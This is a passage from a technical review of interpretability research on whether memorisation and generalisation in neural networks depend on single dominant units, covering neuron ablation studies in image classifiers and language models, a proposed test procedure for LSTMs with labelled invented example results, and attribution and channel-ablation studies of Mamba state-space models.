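Changing the prediction required removing an average of 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. For more than 90% of the mislabelled images, removing fewer than ten was enough. The removed neurons were scattered across layers, and these layers were much the same for both kinds of image. This contradicts the common belief that memorisation happens in the last few layers.

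This result is compatible with what Morcos and colleagues found, though the two appear to conflict. A single stored label may depend on only a few neurons, while thousands of stored labels together depend on a large part of the network. Removing neurons at random will then keep disrupting some of the stored labels.

A low count can also occur because the network's answer had only a small lead over the runner-up, so it does not prove that the information is concentrated. Suppose the lead is 2 for a mislabelled image and 6 for a correctly labelled one, and each removal lowers it by 0.4. The leads reach zero after 5 and 15 removals, even though every neuron had the same effect on both images. Matching images by the size of the lead would make the comparison fairer. Maini and colleagues also found that overall training accuracy was about 10% higher after the removals for mislabelled images than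 after those for correctly labelled ones, but removing five neurons would normally do less harm than removing sixteen.

Their second experiment assigned memorisation to chosen neurons from the start. In this method, example-tied dropout, a fixed fraction of each layer's neurons is always active in training. Each training image also has its own small set of the remaining neurons, which are active only when that image comes up. After training, the analyst switches off all the image-specific neurons:

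| Accuracy (%) before → after switching off | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.9 → 95.8 | 99.6 → 1.4 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

The network stopped reproducing nearly all the wrong labels and did no worse on new images. It also stopped reproducing some of the original labels, but most of those images were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled. This is strong evidence that training can confine memorisation to known units, but it doesn't show that ordinary training does so.

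### Steering between a stored answer and a worked-out one

*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses two tasks in which memorisation and generalisation give different answers. In one, the model reads that Rose is an eagle, Rose is crimson and Vicky is an eagle, and must give Vicky's colour. Reasoning from the text gives crimson, but training had linked the name Vicky to another colour, such as red. In the other, the model adds four numbers, but in training the answer was always an arbitrary code when the last two numbers formed one of ten particular pairs.

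Researchers trained GPT-2 from scratch and fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2, a larger pretrained model. To compare memorisation and generalisation on nearly identical inputs, they reordered the statements in the inputs or swapped the first two numbers, and kept the pairs of original and altered inputs where the model switched from one behaviour to the other. They then chose the 5% to 10% of neurons most correlated with the behaviour and shifted their activations towards the other behaviour. As a control, they applied shifts of the same sizes to randomly chosen neurons.

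| Outputs switched to the other behaviour (%) | Stored → reasoned, chosen neurons | Stored → reasoned, random neurons | Reasoned → stored, chosen neurons | Reasoned → stored, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | 83.7 | 8.4 | 35.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-2, addition | 70.3 | 6.3 | 67.6 | 0 |
| LLaMA, colours | 65.9 | 73.2 | 50.9 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA, addition | 92.3 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |

The GPT-2 results are good evidence that the chosen neurons influence whether the model memorises or generalises. On LLaMA's colour task, random shifts produced the reasoned answer more often than targeted shifts did, so that result isn't evidence that the chosen neurons have a special role. On LLaMA's addition task, random shifts broke the model completely, producing only outputs that fitted neither behaviour, so they are a weak comparison for the targeted shifts.

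Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation is the more fragile state, reporting that GPT-2 kept its stored answer under random shifts in 8.4% of cases. In their results table, however, 8.4% is the share of cases in which it switched to the reasoned answer, and it kept the stored answer in 86.8%. GPT-2 kept its reasoned answer in 95.2% of cases, so the difference between the two states is much smaller in this model than their text suggests.

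The neurons also transferred unevenly between tasks. Those found in the addition task turned 65.9% of stored colour answers into reasoned ones, but those found in the colour task did the same for only 15.4% of stored addition answers. If the model had one general set of memorisation neurons, we would expect more even transfer. None of these results concerns a single dominant unit, since 5% to 10% of the neurons in such a model is hundreds or thousands.

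### When stored answers use the general computation

Researchers who look for separate neurons assume that a network stores exceptions separately from its rule. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found much more overlap between the two. They trained small transformers on two tasks, with 5% of the answers in the training data wrong. One task was adding four-digit numbers, with 40,000 training examples. The other was answering two-step questions, such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?"

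On the addition task, the network first learned to add. By step 4,000 it gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled training examples, although it had seen only wrong answers for them. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong answers it had been trained on, but it still computed the correct ones first. When the researchers decoded the third of the four layers, they recovered the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled examples and the stored wrong digit for about 10%. In the fourth layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

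In the two-step task, the network has to identify Adam's mentor before it can name the mentor's crush. Removing the mentor's identity from the network's activations disrupted correct answers to new questions. It also disrupted memorised wrong answers to a lesser extent, although a memorised answer shouldn't need this intermediate step.

They also compared individual neurons before and after the network memorised the wrong answers. One neuron responded to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation for 3,536 + 4,028 (7,564) was 2.07 before the network learned to answer 6,108 and 0.18 afterwards, while its overall pattern stayed much the same. Restoring the earlier activations in the upper layers removed most of the memorised answers and left accuracy on new sums intact.

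A neuron like this is used for both the rule and the exception, so it is wrong to call it just a "memorisation neuron" or a "generalisation neuron". If a recurrent network works in the same way, silencing a unit that carries a general variable could also destroy memorised answers that depend on it. A fall in accuracy on memorised examples would therefore not prove that the unit stores them. The order of learning may differ in other networks, since the ones in this study were small and had few wrong labels, and others are known to memorise first and generalise later.

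### Prominent neurons that lower accuracy

High attribution doesn't guarantee that a neuron helps. In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to score the neurons of four language models on multiple-choice tasks. They moved each neuron's weight from zero to its actual value, rather than moving an activation from its baseline, and attributed the model's highest output score, whether or not that answer was right. They averaged the scores over ten examples, then removed the highest-scoring neurons from a single layer.

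Removing the prominent neurons in the chosen layers raised LLaMA 2 7B's score from 70.5% to 78.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 88.6% to 93.5% on the sentiment task SST-2. Removing random neurons left both scores almost unchanged. Removing prominent neurons also raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 42.5% to 52.9% on a sentiment task with five categories. These neurons had therefore been pushing the models towards wrong answers fairly often.

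Ali and colleagues interpret these neurons as mechanisms that suited the training data but transfer badly to other tasks. That is plausible, but we can't tell what a neuron had learned from a gain in accuracy. They also chose the layer, and the fraction of its neurons to remove in steps of 5%, by testing which choice worked best on a small set of examples. In other layers, removing the top-scoring neurons made performance worse, so the result shows that prominent neurons can be harmful, not that they usually are. Even the smallest fraction, 5%, is about 550 neurons in a layer of LLaMA 2.

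### Why dominance cannot settle the question

The neuron-level studies and the recurrent cases together suggest that concentration in a few units is not a reliable sign of memorisation, though none of the neuron-level studies tested a recurrent network. Lakretz and colleagues found units that carry grammatical number across many English sentences, so a dominant unit can support generalisation. If the training set is small enough, a single unit could also respond to one unusual opening word and produce the answer paired with it in training.

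A third possibility, which is easier to miss, is that the unit holds a general variable but the network uses it in an incomplete rule. Suppose that every unbalanced string in the training data has different numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network can then classify the training data with one unit that adds 1 for "(" and subtracts 1 for ")", and a check that the total ends at zero. This also works on held-out strings from the same source, on longer strings and on deeper ones. But it wrongly accepts ")(", because the total ends at zero and the network doesn't check that it never goes below zero along the way.

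The count itself is correct, and an attribution or a plot would identify the unit accurately. The problem shows only on strings where the full rule and the incomplete one give different answers. Held-out examples reveal memorisation but not a shortcut that works throughout the dataset, so the procedure has to include both kinds of test.

### A procedure for recurrent networks

The first step is to compare the candidate unit's share of the absolute contributions on training and held-out examples, using the same target, time step and baseline, and sequences of similar length. The share should be about the same on both sets if the unit helps apply a general rule, but much smaller on held-out examples if the unit recognises particular training sequences. When there are two possible answers, the share does not depend on which is right, because swapping them only reverses the signs of the contributions.

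The second step is a random-label control. The analyst trains networks of the same design on the same sequences with shuffled labels until they match the original network's training accuracy, then compares their top shares and removal curves with the original's. Each kind of network needs several runs because starting weights alone can change how concentrated a network is. A milder version shuffles only 5% or 10% of the labels, as the image and addition studies did, so that one network learns both a rule and known exceptions.

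The next step is to test the network on sequences that the training data did not cover. These should vary length, nesting depth and construction separately, because the parenthesis LSTM handled extra length but not extra depth. The most informative sequences are those on which the suspected shortcut and the full rule give different answers.

The last step is to ablate the candidate unit at every time step, measure both training and held-out accuracy, and compare the results with those from ablating matched control units. It helps to separate the results by type of example, because the effect can vary between them. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020), removing nine "controller" units from a 650-unit LSTM layer lowered the probability of the correct next word more than removing random units did, but the drop was smaller at the ends of sentences.

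If the analyst saved copies of the network during training, these measurements are worth repeating on the earlier ones. A unit that becomes dominant while held-out accuracy is rising is more likely to implement the rule than one that becomes dominant only after accuracy has stopped improving.

### Reading the outcomes

The following numbers are invented. Three LSTMs judge whether strings of parentheses are balanced, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In each LSTM, one unit has a share of 0.60 on the training strings. The "reordered" strings are all unbalanced but have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses.

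| Invented results | Full rule | Shortcut | Memorised strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit's share, training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Unit's share, held-out | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy, training | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy, held-out | 98% | 98% | 54% |
| Accuracy, longer and deeper | 96% | 97% | 50% |
| Accuracy, reordered | 97% | 3% | 51% |
| Training accuracy without the unit | 56% | 55% | 71% |
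| Held-out accuracy without the unit | 55% | 55% | 52% |

The first two networks look the same until they are tested on the reordered strings. The shortcut network then scores far below chance because it accepts nearly all of them, so its errors are systematic rather than random.

In the third network, the unit loses most of its share on new strings, and held-out accuracy is 54%, close to guessing. Ablating the unit lowers training accuracy by 28 points and held-out accuracy by only 2. The small held-out drop means little, because held-out accuracy was already near chance and, with 1,000 strings, has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The intact network's low held-out accuracy is the evidence for memorisation, and the ablation shows that this unit is involved.

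The shuffled-label control helps explain where the concentration comes from. If the top share averages 0.60 in networks trained with correct labels and 0.08 in networks trained with shuffled ones, the unit probably reflects a regularity in the task, although that regularity could be a shortcut. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.57, the design or the training settings produce a dominant unit whatever the labels are, and dominance is not evidence of what the network learned. Dixit and colleagues showed that a penalty on the weights can concentrate a network's function in this way.

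Many real networks will have both a rule and some memorised examples. Suppose another LSTM is trained with 5% of its labels reversed, and the analyst ablates two of its units in turn (these numbers are invented too):

| Invented accuracy (%) | Correctly labelled training strings | Mislabelled training strings | Held-out strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 99 | 97 | 96 |
| Without unit A | 58 | 52 | 57 |
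| Without unit B | 98 | 12 | 96 |

The exceptions depend on unit B. Without it, the network gives the true answer for 88% of the mislabelled strings, so the rule still works. Unit A serves the rule, since held-out accuracy collapses without it. Accuracy on the mislabelled strings also falls to about chance when unit A is ablated, which would fit exceptions built on the general computation, as in the addition networks. An analyst who ablated unit A and looked only at the mislabelled strings would have wrongly concluded that the network stores them there.

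## Applying the method to state-space models

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, is a recurrent architecture that competes with transformers at language modeling. It is a state-space model, meaning that it reads a sequence step by step and keeps a state of fixed size. An analyst can score and silence parts of that state much as in an LSTM, but the state has far more parts and Mamba's gates work differently.

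### How Mamba carries state

Each Mamba layer has many channels, and each channel keeps a few numbers called state coordinates. For channel $d$ and coordinate $n$, the update is

$$h_{t,d,n}=e^{\Delta_{t,d}A_{d,n}}\,h_{t-1,d,n}+\Delta_{t,d}\,B_{t,n}\,x_{t,d},\qquad y_{t,d}=\sum_n C_{t,n}\,h_{t,d,n}$$

Here $x_{t,d}$ is the channel's input and $y_{t,d}$ its output. $A_{d,n}$ is negative and fixed after training. The network computes $B_{t,n}$, $C_{t,n}$ and $\Delta_{t,d}$ from the layer's input at each step, which is why Mamba is called a *selective* state-space model. $B_{t,n}$ controls what a coordinate takes in, and $C_{t,n}$ controls what it passes on. The step size $\Delta_{t,d}$ is positive and controls both forgetting and writing, for which an LSTM has separate gates. With $A=-1$, a step size of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old value and multiplies the new content by 0.01, while a step size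 of 2 keeps 13.5% and multiplies the new content by 2.

The closest equivalent of an LSTM cell is a single state coordinate. Mamba-130M, the smallest of the original language models, has 24 layers of 1,536 channels with 16 coordinates each, or about 590,000 in total. The 16 coordinates in a channel can hold information that decays at different rates. Most studies score whole channels or layers instead of coordinates, so any claim about a "unit" in Mamba needs a definition of the term.

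Coordinates in the same layer do not affect each other, unlike the units of an LSTM. Mamba's factors depend only on the layer's input, so silencing one coordinate changes the input to later layers but not the rest of that layer's state. Most rotations of the state would mix coordinates with different decay rates, and the update could then no longer treat each coordinate separately. This makes coordinates natural units for studying how long a layer keeps information, but the network can still spread one variable over many of them.

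### Write, decay and read

If we hold the input-dependent factors at the values they took for a given sequence, the state is a plain weighted sum of past inputs. The contribution of the input at step $t$ to the output at step $T$, through one coordinate, is

$$a_{t,d,n}=\underbrace{C_{T,n}}_{\text{read}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{s=t+1}^{T}e^{\Delta_{s,d}A_{d,n}}}_{\text{decay}}\;\underbrace{\Delta_{t,d}\,B_{t,n}\,x_{t,d}}_{\text{write}}$$

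Adding these terms over all steps and coordinates gives $y_{T,d}$ exactly. An LSTM's cell state can be split the same way, but here the split extends to the layer's output because there is no tanh between the state and it.

Small differences in decay matter a great deal over long distances. A coordinate that keeps 99% of its value at each step still has 37% after 100 steps, while one that keeps 90% has about 0.003%. Suppose the slower coordinate takes in 0.1 from some input, the faster one takes in 1, and both have a read factor of 1:

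| Steps since the input | Contribution at 0.99 per step | Contribution at 0.9 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.349 |
| 25 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.00003 |

The faster coordinate dominates at 10 steps and is irrelevant at 100. An analyst who ranks coordinates on short prompts could therefore pick the wrong ones for long prompts.

### What fixed factors leave out

The split credits each input with what it added to the state, but not with how it changed the factors. For example, a full stop may produce a large step size that clears the state. With the factors held fixed, the full stop gets credit only for the little it added, even though its main effect was to erase what the state already held.

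How much this omission matters depends on the task. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested Mamba-130M on sequences of 256 random tokens repeated twice, where the model can predict the second copy only by recalling the first. They removed the input dependence of the step sizes, $B$, and $C$ by replacing them with averages. The intact model got 19.1% of the second copy right. After they replaced $B$ or $C$ alone in all 24 layers, it got none right.

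The image classifier MambaVision-T depended on selection much less. It combines six Mamba mixers with six attention mixers (a mixer is the part of a block that moves information between positions in the image). Disabling all six Mamba mixers lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. Removing only the factors' dependence on the particular image lowered it by 0.79 points, or 20% as much. In two larger versions, the shares were 32% and 28%. An attribution with fixed factors therefore misses a modest part of what the Mamba mixers do in this classifier, but an essential part of how a language model copies text.

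### MambaLRP and MambaLIFT

A full network also passes each layer's output through other operations, so the exact split for one layer does not explain the final prediction. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the target score backwards through the network and tries to preserve its total at every layer. They started from input times gradient and found three places in Mamba where the total changed:

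- The activation function SiLU multiplies its input by a sigmoid of the same input. MambaLRP treats the sigmoid as a constant.
- The state update multiplies the state and the input by factors that depend on the input. MambaLRP treats those factors as constants.
- An input-dependent gate multiplies the layer's output, which doubles the total. MambaLRP corrects this with the half rule that Arora and colleagues use in transformers.

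After these changes, one backward pass gives the scores. On Mamba-130M and an image model, the scores added up to the output much more closely than those from input times gradient. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to biases. But the scores add up this closely because the method leaves out the second effect, so the close match is not evidence that selection is unimportant.

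*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed) instead divides credit between the content and the factors. The method attributes the difference between the scores for an image and a reference image. When two quantities change together, each gets the effect of its own change plus half of their joint effect. For example, suppose the step size rises from 1 to 3, the content rises from 2 to 4, and $B$ stays at 1, so the product rises from 2 to 12. Changing only the step size would add 4, changing only the content would add 2, and the remaining 4 comes from changing both. The step size gets 6 and the content gets 4. When all three quantities change, each also gets a third of the three-way effect, and the resulting credits match the Shapley values for the product.

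This more complete accounting made little difference to the ranking of pixels. Kakati and Puhan replaced pixels in 1,000 images, either most relevant first or least relevant first, and measured the gap between the two score curves. On the smaller of two VMamba models, the gap was 4.16 for MambaLIFT, 3.88 for MambaLRP and 2.54 for integrated gradients with the same references. On the larger model, MambaLIFT's gap was only 0.09 larger than MambaLRP's. When the replacement pixels were blurred instead of plain-coloured, the two methods were nearly equal on both models. MambaLIFT took 3 to 9 seconds per image on the smaller model, while MambaLRP took 0.06.

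For anyone looking for dominant units, the study's most useful result is that MambaLIFT's attributions did not match the effects of replacing the information they scored. With noise images as references, MambaLIFT assigned 30% of the score difference to information carried in the state from earlier steps. When the researchers replaced that information with its reference value, the score *rose* by 29% of the difference. The assigned share also changed with the reference, from 10% for a plain colour to 56% for a blurred image. For single blocks, the rank correlation between MambaLIFT's score for memory and the effect of replacing it was −0.11, and for selection it was −0.09.

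An attribution can thus sum correctly to 15 decimal places and still predict the wrong sign for an intervention's effect. For very small changes, the attribution and the intervention agreed to within 0.14%, so the disagreement comes from how large changes interact. These VMamba models also have only one coordinate per channel, so the study does not test how well either method divides credit among several coordinates.

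### Silencing high-scoring channels

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few channels support recall. They built prompts of random tokens in which one "anchor" token recurred, ended each prompt with the anchor, and measured the probability of the tokens that had followed it earlier. In a second task, the prompt contained five short episodes separated by 200 random tokens. Each episode contained its own cue, an anchor shared by all five, and its own target. The model had to produce the target that matched the final cue.

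They tested Mamba-130M, Falcon-Mamba 7B and RecurrentGemma 9B, which combines a different recurrent layer with attention. Each channel's score was the average size of its activation times its gradient, with the log-probability of the right token as the target. The activation is what the recurrent block adds to the network's main stream of activations, not the state itself. They zeroed the top 1%, 5% or 10% of channels and compared the damage with that from equal numbers of random channels:

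| Loss of recall (%), top / random channels | 1% cut | 5% cut | 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, repeated anchor | 67.8 / −91.7 | 98.4 / 6.2 | 94.2 / 58.3 |
| RecurrentGemma, repeated anchor | −17.2 / 9.6 | 68.2 / 43.2 | 96.9 / 58.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba, repeated anchor | 11.2 / 35.7 | 92.6 / 11.0 | 90.4 / 38.5 |
| Mamba, episodes | 16.4 / −69.7 | 64.1 / 27.3 | 82.3 / 62.1 |
| RecurrentGemma, episodes | −7.3 / 14.7 | 65.2 / 44.0 | 91.6 / 70.1 |

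Bajaj and colleagues do not define the signs of their numbers, but their conclusions make sense only if positive numbers are losses. Falcon-Mamba needed too much compute for the second task.

Removing the top 5% of channels did more damage than removing a random 5% in all five comparisons, by 21 to 92 points. At 1%, the results are erratic: removing random channels did more damage in three comparisons, and nearly doubled Mamba's recall on the first task. Without a measure of how much the results vary between random sets, even the large difference for Mamba at 1% is hard to interpret. If the cut covers all 24 layers of Mamba, with 768 output channels each, 1% is about 180 channels, and the clear effect at 5% comes from removing more than 900.

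In the transformers they tested, Bajaj and colleagues ablated induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They call the high-scoring channels "functionally analogous" to these heads but do not claim a one-to-one match. They are right to be cautious, because researchers know how an induction head finds the token to copy but cannot tell from a high gradient score how a channel helps.

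*Beyond Semantics* selects channels by their effect on the output, while *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) selects them by how well they retain early input. A channel qualifies if more than 70% of its states exceed a retention threshold of 0.7. Layer 17 had an unusually large number of these channels. The researchers ablated the channels' forget gates in the three layers with the most of them, which hurt performance more than a random ablation, which left it largely intact. Slow decay is a good way to find candidates for long-range memory, but it is only one of the three factors, so a coordinate that keeps 99% of its value per step still contributes nothing if its write or read factor is zero.

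### A bottleneck of several hundred channels

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, claim that Mamba routes information through a small number of dominant subspaces, and that amplifying them improves the model. Each of these subspaces appears to be a single channel, because they are indexed from 0 to 767, though a subspace can in general be any set of directions.

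They compared the layers of Mamba-130M using a measure of how widely each layer's parameters contribute, and chose layer 20, where the measure peaked. From that layer, they kept the 668 channels whose activations varied most across a large body of text, then zeroed each one separately. Zeroing any of 435 channels lowered next-token accuracy by at least 2%. Zeroing any of another 155 had little effect, and zeroing any of the remaining 78 raised accuracy. They then multiplied the activations of the 435 by 5 and those of the 155 by 2, without retraining the model.

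Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. On RULER, a test of recall from long texts, Mamba-130M's average rose from 72.6% to 78.3%. Other results are less convincing. On the text used to tune the method, the best multiplier raised accuracy only from 47.0% to 48.5%. For Mamba alone, they report an average gain of 23.32% and a largest gain of 17.5%, which cannot both be right if they are on the same scale. They report the largest gain on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but another table lists 72.5% on IFEval both with and without steering.

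The bottleneck also spans most of the layer, since the method amplifies 590 of its 768 channels (77%). If 435 channels each lowered accuracy by 2% independently, their combined effect would be 870%, so their effects must overlap heavily. In a separate test, silencing the selected channels together raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%, while silencing a random selection lowered it to 50.0%. Mohan and colleagues take this as evidence that the layer compresses information too much. But if amplifying a group and silencing it both help, a simple ranking by importance cannot describe what the group does.

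The strongest candidate for a single point of control is the bias that sets the step size in layer 20. Ablating it changed 45% of predictions. But this bias is a vector with a separate value for each channel, so removing it changes the decay of the whole layer. Mohan and colleagues also retrained a modified design, Stable-Mamba, which has parallel memories with different decay rates and raised the RULER average to 81.7%. Stable-Mamba includes several other changes that they did not test separately, so its gains don't show that the original bottleneck caused the problem.

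### Blocks and size-matched controls

None of these channel studies tests whether the damage comes from losing information or just from disturbing the network. Kousar and Zia controlled for this in MambaVision by replacing a mixer's output with its mean, then repeating the test with the same change shuffled among the channels. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer matches what the mixer computed.

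On 50,000 images, the real ablation and its shuffled control lowered MambaVision's accuracy by almost the same amount. Replacing the output of the mixer that looked most important, an attention mixer, lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while the shuffled versions lowered it by an average of 1.29. Averaged over the 12 mixers of the smallest model, the difference was 0.016 points. The method can detect lost information, since the real ablation was up to 4.2 points worse than its control in DeiT-Small, an image transformer. The difference is smaller in MambaVision partly because removing any one mixer does so little damage. Relative to that damage, the part due to lost information was about as large as in Swin-T, another image transformer.

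Removing several mixers together gave a different result:

| Fall in accuracy (points), MambaVision-T | Six Mamba mixers | Six attention mixers |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the six separate ablations | 1.06 | 2.96 |
| All six ablated together | 3.90 | 20.58 |
| All six shuffled together | 1.80 | 7.81 |

For the last row, Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for all the mixers in a stage of the network, so that changes that normally reinforce each other still did. The real ablations still did far more damage than the shuffled changes, so each group carries information that tests of single mixers don't detect. For most pairs of neighbouring mixers, though, the shuffled changes reproduced nearly all of the extra damage. The Mamba mixers always come before the attention mixers within a stage, so the larger loss from ablating the attention mixers could be due to their position rather than their type.

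### Single units or groups

The evidence suggests that state-space models rely on groups of components, some of them large. The most consistent channel result requires cutting 5% of the channels, the bottleneck covers most of a layer, and the contribution of MambaVision's mixers shows only when several are removed. None of these results resembles the two grammatical-number units that Lakretz and colleagues found in an LSTM.

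Researchers have also searched Mamba much less thoroughly for a single dominant unit. Lakretz and colleagues silenced each unit on sentences that required one specific fact. In Mamba, researchers have mostly silenced channels in bulk. When they silenced individual channels in layer 20, they measured general next-token accuracy, which could hide a channel that matters only for one kind of sentence. A single state coordinate could also dominate a long-range prediction without standing out in its channel's total output.

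In a fair test, the analyst would use sentences like "the boy near the cars" and rank state coordinates by the product of write, decay and read, multiplied by the effect of the layer's output on the choice of verb. The analyst could then silence the top few hundred coordinates one at a time, with size-matched controls, because silencing every coordinate would mean running the model 590,000 times, which would take too much compute. Coordinates that matter mainly by changing the factors in later layers might rank low, so the analyst should also silence a random sample of the low-scoring ones.
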